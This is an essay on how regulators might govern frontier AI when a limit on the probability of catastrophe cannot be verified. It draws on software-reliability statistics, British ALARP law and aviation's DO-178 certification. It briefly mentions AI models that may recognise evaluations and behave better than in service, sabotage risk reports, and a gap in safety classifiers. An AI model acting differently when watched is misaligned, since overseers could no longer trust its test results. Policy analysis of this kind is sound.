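# Regulating AI when a limit on the probability of catastrophe cannot be verified

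## Why a limit on the probability of catastrophe may be impossible to check

Regulators of dangerous technologies often set a limit on how likely a disaster may be. Under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it exceeds one in ten thousand per plant-year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the term "risk threshold" for such a limit on estimated risk, stated as the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. The paper asks whether companies and governments should set such thresholds for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

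Suppose a government barred developers from running any model with a yearly probability above one in ten thousand of causing a catastrophe, meaning mass death or worse, up to human extinction. This would be lenient by the standards of other industries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, one survey cited by Koessler et al. found accepted probabilities between one in a million and one in a hundred billion per year.

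Verification here means establishing from evidence, to a stated level of confidence, that a system meets the limit. A model could be perfectly safe and still fail verification because there is not enough evidence to show that it meets the limit. Even where the evidence exists, a regulator needs access to the model and the company's records, enough expertise to judge them, and independence from the company to check it.

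### What a clean record proves

The simplest evidence is a record of operation without a catastrophe. If the yearly probability of catastrophe is p and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, this chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n years without a catastrophe, an observer can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n.

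Ten years without a catastrophe are consistent with a yearly probability as high as about one in four, and a hundred such years support a bound of 3% a year. Supporting a bound of one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, and the system and its surroundings would have to stay comparable throughout.

Some industries shorten the wait by pooling experience from similar units. A hundred similar reactors, for example, produce a hundred reactor-years of experience every calendar year. A popular AI model gains much less from its many copies. The limit applies to everything the model does in the world, and the copies share whatever flaws it has, so a million copies running for a year count as one year of experience with that model.

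Bayesian statistics, which update an observer's prior beliefs on the evidence, do little to make such a limit checkable. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who begins with no opinion about a system's failure rate and sees it run without failure for a time t₀. The observer's probability that it will survive a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the system has an even chance of running for another t₀ without failure. On this formula, an observer who wants to be 99.99% sure of the next year first needs 9,999 years without failure. An observer with a strong prior belief in the system's safety needs fewer, but then the confidence comes largely from that belief. In one of their examples, someone who requires a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand hours, must more or less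 believe that the system meets the requirement before the test begins.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about computers in aircraft, trains and power stations, some of which had to fail less than once in a billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA took up the same problem in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They called failure rates below one in ten million per hour ultrareliable and judged that statistical testing could not verify them. A limit of one in ten thousand per year is about one in a hundred million per hour, which is less strict than one in a billion but still within the ultrareliable range.

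A safety limit might allow a system one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one test unit would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing. Ten thousand units running side by side would still take about 114 years to produce a failure, and one failure is too few to estimate the rate reliably.

Engineers had hoped to get around this with reliability growth models. These are curves fitted to a program's falling failure rate as programmers fix its bugs, then extended to predict the rate after the next fix. Butler and Finelli tried one on data from six experimental programs. The first program failed on 98% of inputs after one fix and on less than 0.1% after six. By extending the curve, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across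 the six programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Testing would take this long because the bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the average time to failure the program had achieved by then, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

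Redundancy works well for hardware, but its benefit is hard to verify for software. Suppose separate teams write three versions of a program and the versions vote on each result. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence allows, because inputs that are difficult for one team are difficult for the others too. Nobody can confirm independence at the level required without running the tests that the method was supposed to replace.

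Good development practice provides only limited evidence that a product is reliable enough. Suppose a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in each of ten projects. If we begin with no knowledge of the method's success rate, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the probability of another success after n successes in a row as (n + 1)/(n + 2), or eleven in twelve for the eleventh project. That leaves a one-in-twelve chance of missing the target, which is far from assurance. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that we know the first ten products met the target. Mathematical proof has a different weakness, since it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one kind alone, but they did not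 think the gain came close to closing a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Littlewood and Strigini have since qualified their 1993 argument. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can verify. They called it absurd to claim the same limits for all systems, because what a developer can show, and with how much confidence, depends on the particular system and the evidence available for it. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, though the question then became whether the simulator, and the program that marks the answers right or wrong, could be trusted. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise found that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. Butler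 and Finelli had also allowed for an exception: a system that receives one input a month, and that testers can run through an input in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing.

A limit on the probability of catastrophe is easiest to check for small programs with a narrow job and a known range of inputs. Some nuclear protection systems, for example, could in principle consist of a few lines of code. A frontier AI model is at the other extreme because it accepts almost any input and its users connect it to almost anything.

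### When the safety argument may itself be wrong

Since no developer can wait 30,000 years, a developer who wants to claim a very low risk has to argue for it: from tests, from the model's limited abilities, from the safeguards around it. Such an argument ends in a number, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why a regulator should not take that number at face value. It is the probability of catastrophe given that the argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability that matters is then

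P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose a safety argument puts the yearly risk of catastrophe at one in a million, a hundredth of the limit of one in ten thousand. Suppose also that the argument has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 5% if it did. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.000001 × 0.99, or about one in a million, to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.05 × 0.01, or five in ten thousand. The total is about five times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Lowering the argument's estimate to one in a billion would barely change the total. To meet the limit, the developer would have to cut the chance of a flaw to about 0.2%, or show that the model would be fairly safe even if the argument failed.

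Ord and his co-authors looked for base rates to judge whether assuming a 1% chance of a serious flaw is too harsh. Under one statistical model of biomedical publishing, between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and retraction catches only the conspicuous errors. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes. Their most telling case is the safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Physicists had used an argument of about thirty steps to conclude that the chance of creating a form of matter that could consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The collider had been running for five years when two other researchers noticed a flaw in the argument. It relied on the fact that the Earth and other bodies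 had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but anyone alive to make the argument would observe that, however dangerous the collisions were. The corrected analysis gave an even lower risk, so the flaw did no harm, but nobody knew that during those five years.

If the argument behind an estimate of one in a million is flawed, the true probability could be lower or higher, but Ord and his colleagues argue that it could be only slightly lower and might be much higher. A second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses helps, because it reduces the chance that both fail.

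The 5% risk under a flawed argument is the harder problem for a regulator, because nobody has measured it and nobody knows how to. A developer could reply that this risk is closer to 0.5%, which would reduce the total to about half the limit. The model would then pass or fail on a figure that neither side can support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same difficulty for courts. A physicist had spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster, but the chance that the reasoning behind that figure was mistaken was far larger.

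The AI developer Anthropic has already had to correct an argument of this sort. In a risk report published in August 2026, it retroactively revised its earlier rating for one category of chemical and biological weapons risk. That rating had relied partly on classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company later discovered an eleven-month gap in them. The new rating was still no higher than "low".

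### What is different about AI

Nuclear engineers can estimate how often meltdowns will happen without waiting for them. They break the accident into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or a lost power supply, many of which have happened often enough to count, and combine the rates. This method is the best reply to the 30,000-year calculation, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI failures mostly cannot be broken down in the same way. The method assumes that analysts can list the ways a system may fail before it fails. This is difficult for language models because they work in open-ended settings, their internal reasoning is opaque, and they can fail in ways that hide the error. Data on failures are also scarce. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that no relevant historical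 data exist for loss of human control over AI.

Any record a model builds up soon goes out of date. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By mid-July the company had an internal model that was more capable overall than Mythos 5, itself a later release. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even a small repair to conventional software can introduce a new fault of any size, so confidence has to build up again after each change. A new model is a much larger change than a repair, and a developer who carries over evidence from the old model assumes a similarity that nobody can measure well.

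A test predicts how a system will behave in service only if its inputs resemble those the system will meet there. An AI model, unlike a flight computer, may recognise that it is being evaluated and behave better than it would in service. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised this as a weakness of the alignment tests (tests of whether a model pursues the aims its developer intends) when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. If a model does behave this way, thousands of clean test runs establish less than they seem to, and running more of the same tests does not help.

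### How reliable are current estimates?

Researchers have nevertheless begun to estimate AI risks numerically. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one procedure. Analysts break a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into a chain of steps. Experts estimate how much an AI model with given test scores would raise the probability of each step, discuss their answers and estimate again. The analysts then combine the results. Each expert also gives a confidence interval, which covers the expert's uncertainty "within the bounds of the model" but not the chance that the scenario is wrong or that the analysts omitted the dangerous scenario. In the formula above, these intervals describe P(X|A).

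*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends that analysts facing high-stakes decisions present a family of risk curves, with their confidence in each, rather than a single worst case. That would be more honest than giving one figure, but it would not supply missing evidence. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and her co-authors reported that there was no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nevertheless calls for "state of the art" methods, without defining them.

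Existing estimates are also hard to compare. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". That wording doesn't show whether the risk is above or below the limit of one in ten thousand. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over repeated rounds. They saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk if current trends continued. Spread evenly, 10% over five years is about 2% a year, two hundred times the limit. The two assessments don't directly contradict each other, because the survey counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic and asked about AI in general, whereas Anthropic assessed one kind of risk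 from its own models. But a regulator who had to choose a number from this evidence could justify a very wide range of estimates.

Checking a developer's estimate from outside is even harder. Koessler and her co-authors point out that the necessary knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A binding threshold also gives developers a reason to estimate low, and the process is subjective enough to let them. Koessler and her co-authors conclude that regulators may have to make their own estimates, and that for now such estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. Ziosi and her co-authors describe independent audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes block publication.

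A competent outsider with good access can still tell a weak argument about risk from a strong one, though this falls well short of confirming a probability. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material that Anthropic had agreed to share, concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

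### What remains open to a regulator

Thinking in probabilities is still useful. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested figures from expert judgement, and that they have no alternative when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options. That seems right. A rough estimate can show which danger deserves attention first, or that a proposed safeguard is worth adopting, but it cannot certify that a model's probability of causing a catastrophe is below a limit of one in ten thousand.

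Littlewood and Strigini named three options when nobody can demonstrate that a system meets a requirement: deploying it with limited confidence that it does, not deploying it, or relaxing the requirement. Relaxing the requirement does little good on its own, since verifying even a limit of one in a hundred per year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. It works better where engineers can design the wider system to depend less on the computer. British nuclear guidelines did not let plant designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in ten thousand demands, and the industry relied on separate protective systems to provide the remaining protection.

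A regulator willing to accept limited confidence can require developers to keep reducing risk, whatever the total risk, until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. Regulators can also prescribe how developers must work and send in auditors, much as aviation authorities do for flight software instead of requiring a measured failure rate. They can limit what a model is able to do, which evaluators can test more reliably than risk, and use rough risk estimates to help set each limit. A stricter law would keep a model off the market unless its developer can demonstrate safety to a stated standard. If no developer can meet that standard, governments can pause frontier development until a stated condition holds, or forgo it altogether.

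## Reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires whoever runs a mine, a factory or a reactor to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. For most of the dangers the law covers, this does not depend on measuring the total risk. Under such a rule, a regulator of frontier AI would ask what else a developer could do to lower the probability that its model causes a catastrophe, and why the developer has not done it. The regulator would not have to establish that this probability is below one in ten thousand per year.

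### A roof fall in a coal mine

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision. Edwards died when a section of underground roadway collapsed on him, and his widow sued. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to keep the roof and sides of such roads secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to prevent the breach, according to a case note by the charity CASCAIDr (2017). The Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to *Reasonably Practicable*, the Barbados Labour Department's summary of the case law.

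Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. The owner is excused only by proving "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. A measure is therefore still compulsory when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the benefit. Because the burden of proof is on the owner, the owner loses if the evidence is too poor to settle the matter. The court added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide for pipeline operators, still relies on that passage.

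Parliament later attached the same qualification to the general duties in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, presumes that a company will adopt a safety measure. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. A company also cannot reject a measure because it lacks the money. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) holds all operators to the same standard, regardless of what they can afford.

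### Three bands of risk

The cost test is part of a wider framework, which HSE first published for nuclear power stations in 1988. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended it to other work. The framework sorts risks into three bands, with figures for an individual's yearly risk of death.

| Band | Yearly risk of death to one person | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | The activity must change or stop, whatever its benefits, save in exceptional cases |
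| Tolerable if ALARP | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The operator must keep reducing the risk until the next measure is grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The regulator usually asks for nothing more, though reasonably practicable measures remain a duty |

HSE describes these figures as guidelines. In ordinary industry the upper limits rarely matter, because actual risks are far lower. In 1999/2000 the death rate in British construction was about 1 in 21,000, against a limit of 1 in 1,000. In practice, regulation therefore relies almost entirely on the duty to keep reducing risks that are already below the limit.

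The figures describe the risk to one person, which makes them a poor guide to catastrophes. In a world of about 8 billion people, a model with a one in ten thousand yearly chance of killing 10 million would pose a yearly risk of roughly one in eight million to each person, well within the broadly acceptable band. For accidents at a major industrial site that kill many people at once, HSE has a separate criterion. It regards an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE derived this from the risks that ministers had judged just tolerable at Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial plants on the Thames, and warns that it may not suit very different hazards. But if the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, 10 million deaths would become intolerable above about one in a billion a year. The same model's risk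 would then be 100,000 times the limit, so someone has to choose between the two criteria before any measurement begins.

Passing the cost test is enough only if the risk is below the upper limit. Suppose a model's risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, and every remaining safeguard is either useless or ruinously expensive. Its developer has reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable, but the risk is still a hundred times the limit of one in ten thousand. A regulator who relies on ALARP alone is therefore assuming that the risk is below the limit, which nobody can verify.

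### Good practice comes first

Most companies never do the cost calculation. HSE expects them, as a minimum, to follow established good practice "irrespective of specific risk estimates". It takes good practice from legislation, approved codes, government guidance and standards bodies' publications. If good practice is to fit a guard on a machine, the company must fit one no matter how briefly anyone uses the machine. A company that prefers another method has to show that the method works at least as well.

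This makes ALARP workable for inspectors. An inspector can see whether the guard is in place without knowing how many injuries it prevents, because whoever set the standard has already weighed cost against risk. ONR issued a new policy on the subject in 2026. The policy stresses that good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe, and it lists sources inspectors may draw on, from approved codes to international standards (Wangmo, 2026, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*).

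HSE tells its staff not to enforce a higher standard merely because a few employers have adopted it. HSE must first evaluate the standard and recognise it as good practice. A company with a stricter standard of its own may even drop back to the recognised one.

Where a technology is new and has no good practice of its own, HSE tells companies to follow any existing practice that applies and then work from "first principles", comparing the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it. Frontier AI developers would have to do this for most of their safeguards. They would rely on this comparison most heavily where they know least about the risk and the sacrifice.

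### The cost test, step by step

The operator begins with the existing system and lists the measures that could make it safer. HSE wants operators to consider measures that avoid the hazard before those that only control it. The list also has to include measures against unlikely events if the consequences would be severe enough, so a chemical plant should plan for a severe earthquake even though an ordinary factory need not.

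The operator then estimates how much risk each measure would remove. For a measure that prevents deaths, this is the fall in the yearly probability of the accident multiplied by the number of people the accident would kill. Comparing this with the cost of the measure requires a price on preventing one death. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, a figure from the appraisal of road schemes, and twice that for deaths from cancer. Costs include installing and running the measure and any production lost as a direct result, minus any savings. The operator may not inflate them by pricing a deluxe version where a standard one would do.

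In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the operator would adopt the measure only if the benefit at least matched the cost. ALARP multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view, puts the rule for refusing a measure as

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

Neither the courts nor HSE has fixed the factor. HSE reports that nuclear inspectors start from figures it submitted to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The operator must adopt any measure it cannot refuse on this basis.

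Under HSE's rules, an operator cannot use a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument for refusing a measure, or to justify doing less than existing good practice requires. An operator who uses one should also vary the uncertain inputs to see whether the answer changes. In nuclear power the result goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the plant is safe enough, which ONR reviews. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, contrast this with the United States, where the regulator relies more on numerical limits, such as less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. British inspectors have to judge each plant individually, which takes expertise.

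### A worked example for an AI model

Suppose an AI developer could add a safeguard that costs $200 million for the one year a model stays in service. The developer's analysts estimate that it would cut the probability of a catastrophe with 10 million deaths by 5 in 100,000 that year. On average, this prevents 500 deaths (0.00005 × 10,000,000). At $10 million per death prevented, the benefit is $5 billion, or 25 times the cost. The developer would have to adopt the safeguard even without a disproportion factor.

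Now suppose the true reduction is a thousand times smaller, at 5 in 100 million. The safeguard then prevents half a death on average and is worth $5 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must spend up to $50 million on it. The safeguard costs four times as much, so the developer may refuse it.

The answer changes at a risk reduction of 2 in 10 million, where the cost is exactly ten times the benefit. If verifying a yearly risk of one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 years of experience, no one can detect a change that small.

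Testing can sometimes show what proportion of a risk a safeguard removes. Evaluators might find, for instance, that a new filter stops half of the dangerous requests that used to get through. But the cost test depends on the absolute reduction. If the filter halves the risk of catastrophe, it reduces the risk by 1 in 20,000 when the original risk was 1 in 10,000, but by only 1 in 20 million when the original risk was 1 in 10 million. So although ALARP does not formally require anyone to measure the total risk, the cost test can easily end up requiring an estimate of it.

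The rule still requires less than a fixed limit, because a rough range is enough whenever the whole range falls on one side of the dividing line. For a safeguard that costs $200,000, the line is a reduction of 2 in 10 billion in the probability of catastrophe. A developer would find it hard to argue that a sensible filter on questions about making pathogens reduces the probability by less than that. ALARP therefore works best for cheap measures that a developer has neglected. An inspector could order Anthropic to close a gap like the eleven-month one in its filters without estimating the probability of a biological catastrophe.

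For expensive measures, the estimates will often fall on both sides of the threshold for gross disproportion. *Edwards* places the burden of proof on the developer, so a developer that cannot show gross disproportion must adopt the measure. This rule gives a definite answer even when the evidence is poor, but it could also compel a developer to spend $200 million on a safeguard that does almost nothing, leaving less money and fewer staff for other safeguards.

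### When everyone could die

The cost test gives even stranger results if the catastrophe is human extinction. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion. A measure that reduced the yearly probability of extinction by one in a billion would therefore be worth $80 million a year, and with a disproportion factor of 10, a developer would have to pay up to $800 million a year for it. Counting future generations would raise these figures. Almost any proposal would pass the test, including many that nobody could tell apart from useless ones.

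Withholding the model is also a way of reducing the risk. If the model has a one in ten thousand yearly chance of causing extinction, withholding it is worth $8 trillion a year before any disproportion factor, and a developer would struggle to show that the lost benefits were grossly larger. A rule meant to let risky activities go ahead under control would in effect forbid releasing the model, based on a probability that nobody can check. If the true chance were a million times smaller, withholding the model would be worth $8 million a year, and the developer could easily justify releasing it.

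One problem is that HSE never meant its value of a life to be used this way. HSE explains that a value of £1 million means only that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by one in 100,000. Multiplying that value by the number of people alive is a poor guide to what a society would or should give up to avoid its own end. A regulator could cap the benefit, or leave extinction out of the calculation and deal with it by another rule. Either would be a political decision that can't be made using the cost test.

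### Erring towards caution

HSE errs on the side of safety when a risk is uncertain, and more so as the uncertainty grows. It invokes the precautionary principle when there is good reason to think serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote, but the evidence is too uncertain for an ordinary risk assessment. A good reason can be a resemblance to something known to be dangerous, or a sound theoretical account of how the harm would occur. HSE does not treat an absence of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, although it gives some weight to a thorough search that keeps finding nothing.

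Analysts replace the missing numbers with a credible scenario. If a chemical might cause cancer, they assume that it does, which leads to strict controls. When the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, they assume that it will happen and focus on the consequences.

Assuming the worst works well for a suspect chemical, because the industry can apply the controls it already has for chemicals known to cause cancer. No equivalent set of proven controls exists for an AI system that might escape human control. A developer that assumes the worst knows it should do more, but not what to do or when it has done enough. And if analysts assume in the cost test that the catastrophe will happen, the benefit of any effective safeguard becomes astronomical again.

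HSE also distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance, by which it means not knowing what could go wrong. To address ignorance, it suggests consulting widely across disciplines and exposing the analysis to outside criticism early. However, the legal duty generally covers only reasonably foreseeable harm, so a developer that overlooked a truly novel kind of failure might still have complied with ALARP.

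HSE can place an activity in the unacceptable band without a numerical estimate of its risk, which may be the most useful part of its approach for AI. It would do so if the risks were so high, and so hard to control, that it could not be confident in any reasonable control measure. Britain banned the making and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967 on this kind of reasoning, because exposure to it is very difficult to control. HSE likewise said that it would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, because under some conditions the loss of liquid coolant speeds up the nuclear reaction. That judgement about the design did not depend on an estimate of how often such reactors explode. A regulator could similarly ask whether anyone has a control for a frontier model that they would trust to work. HSE notes that outright bans of this kind are rare.

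### The dispute over gross disproportion

The rule is being criticized in the nuclear industry, which developed it furthest. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, 2025), commissioned by the British government, named risk aversion as one of three basic causes of high cost and delay. Nuclear Engineering International reported the taskforce's complaint that ALARP sometimes works as "a ratchet that demands ever-lower risk levels", even where the benefits are negligible. The taskforce wanted the government, rather than individual regulators, to define how much risk is tolerable.

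The review also proposed dropping the gross disproportion test and asking only whether a measure is proportionate. Burges Salmon, a law firm, traces the idea to a judgment in *Quantum v Baker* that described the test as "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Economists similarly object that some regulators read ALARP as requiring measures that cost more than they are worth, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* tries to resolve this objection.

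The government accepted all 47 of the review's recommendations in March 2026, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). Wangmo reports that the promised clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late by the end of September. For work outside the nuclear industry, HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors but says it does not intend to change the principles of its three-band framework.

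The United States may go further and abolish the related principle for radiation, "as low as reasonably achievable", after 50 years. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to keep the maximum doses but replace the duty to reduce doses further with a "graded approach" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice*). The radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey told Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, that the principle had been a fair idea but in practice drove companies to ever stricter measures and left unclear what counts as reasonable.

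The ratchet is a danger for AI too, perhaps a greater one, because a developer who has to prove that a safeguard is not worth its cost will seldom have the evidence. But the dispute over the disproportion factor matters less for AI than for reactors. In the worked example, removing the factor of 10 would raise the risk reduction needed to justify the safeguard from 2 in 10 million to 2 in a million, while the uncertainty about the reduction spanned a factor of a thousand. The American plan would be a bad model for frontier AI. Without the duty to reduce doses further, radiation inspectors can still measure a dose and enforce the maximum, but an AI regulator that cannot verify a limit on the probability of catastrophe would have very little left to enforce.

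### Applying ALARP to AI

The most detailed proposal, *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), concerns a much simpler system than a frontier model. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, several of whom work at HSE, trained a neural network to find defects in X-ray images of welds. They tested it on 246 images and used the results to estimate how often it makes each kind of mistake, and how uncertain each estimate is. They then compared the expected cost of using a human inspector, the network alone, or a hybrid in which the network refers the more serious suspected defects to the inspector.

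For a sound weld, the inspector costs £350 and the hybrid about £44. For a cracked weld, the inspector is cheaper, at about £1,350 compared with about £3,440 for the hybrid, because the network sometimes passes a crack as sound and the weld may later fail. If the three kinds of defect are equally common, the hybrid is the better choice when more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound.

Their method also shows when to stop testing. More tests are worth paying for only if the results might change which arrangement is best. For a project with 100 images of one type of defect, perfect knowledge of the network's reliability would be worth £5,107. If further testing costs more than that, they treat the risk from the model as ALARP. This demands less of an operator than *Edwards* does, since testing may stop as soon as its cost exceeds its benefit, even if the cost is not grossly disproportionate.

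Di Francesco and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of a human inspector who never makes a mistake is unrealistic, but they say the method works equally well with actual error rates. The method does require a list of the possible situations, a price for each failure, and tests that resemble real use. A weld is either sound or defective in one of a few known ways, and the network cannot detect that it is being tested. Di Francesco and colleagues expect their framework to apply wherever computer models inform high-consequence decisions, but I see no way to apply it to a frontier model without first inventing most of the inputs.

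*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies ALARP to frontier AI. It notes that engineers usually score a risk by combining its probability with its severity, and that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, so even a negligible probability seems intolerable. To resolve this, it proposes ALARP, under which a developer may deploy a system once limiting the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement gained. In the paper's example, a model has learned about chemical and biological weapons from training data, and the developer cannot filter out all of that material. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, finds that this is imperfect, adds another kind of safety training, and then records and accepts the remaining risk.

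This is a sensible way of working because it requires the developer to record each hazard, what it did in response and what it left undone, from early development to the model's retirement. But ALARP does not solve the problem of infinite severity. If the harm is infinite, any measure that makes it even slightly less likely has infinite benefit, and no finite cost can be grossly disproportionate to that. The developer in the example can stop adding measures only because somebody has implicitly treated the harm as finite or the remaining reduction in risk as zero.

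Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may work poorly for frontier AI, and that the field lacks the established regulations and standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. Ziosi and colleagues list ALARP among the traditional techniques for deciding whether to accept a risk, but observe that leading AI companies instead use capability thresholds, often without a margin for error in their tests.

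The lack of standards is the most serious obstacle, and the one a regulator can do most about. HSE settles what counts as good practice by reaching a consensus with employers, trade unions, professional bodies and others. In frontier AI, a few companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, and they would benefit from a consensus close to what they already do. A regulator would need enough expertise of its own to recognise a better safeguard at one company and require the others to adopt it.

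## Prescribed processes and audits in place of a measured risk

A process rule sets out how a developer must work and what it must record, but sets no level of risk for the result. Under ALARP, a developer still has to estimate how much risk a safeguard would remove before refusing it. With a process rule, an inspector can judge compliance from records that show whether the developer ran the required tests, who reviewed them and what the company did about any failures. Civil aviation has regulated software this way for decades because nobody could verify that software met the industry's numerical target.

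### How aviation certifies software

The target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours applies to an aircraft's systems. Engineers can combine measured failure rates for pumps, wires and sensors to show that the hardware meets it. For software they follow DO-178, a standard from the American body RTCA. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes a warning in version C of the standard, issued in 2011, that developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate. RTCA did not trust the available methods for predicting such a rate.

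Engineers first list the ways each aircraft function could fail and grade each failure by its worst effect, from catastrophic through hazardous, major and minor to no effect. Software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure is Level A, and software that cannot affect safety is Level E. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. DO-178C sets 71 for Level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must also carry out many of the checks.

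The developer writes plans, turns the system's needs into detailed requirements, and writes code to meet them. The developer must link every requirement to code and a test, and every piece of code to a requirement. Testers also measure how much of the program their tests exercise. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the software acts only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

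Certifiers from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or engineers it authorises, typically review a project four times: during planning, development and testing, and at the end. They choose a requirement and trace it through the design and code to the test results. They also check how the team handled the errors it found, and confirm that the program going into the aircraft is the one the team tested.

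### The dispute over the missing number

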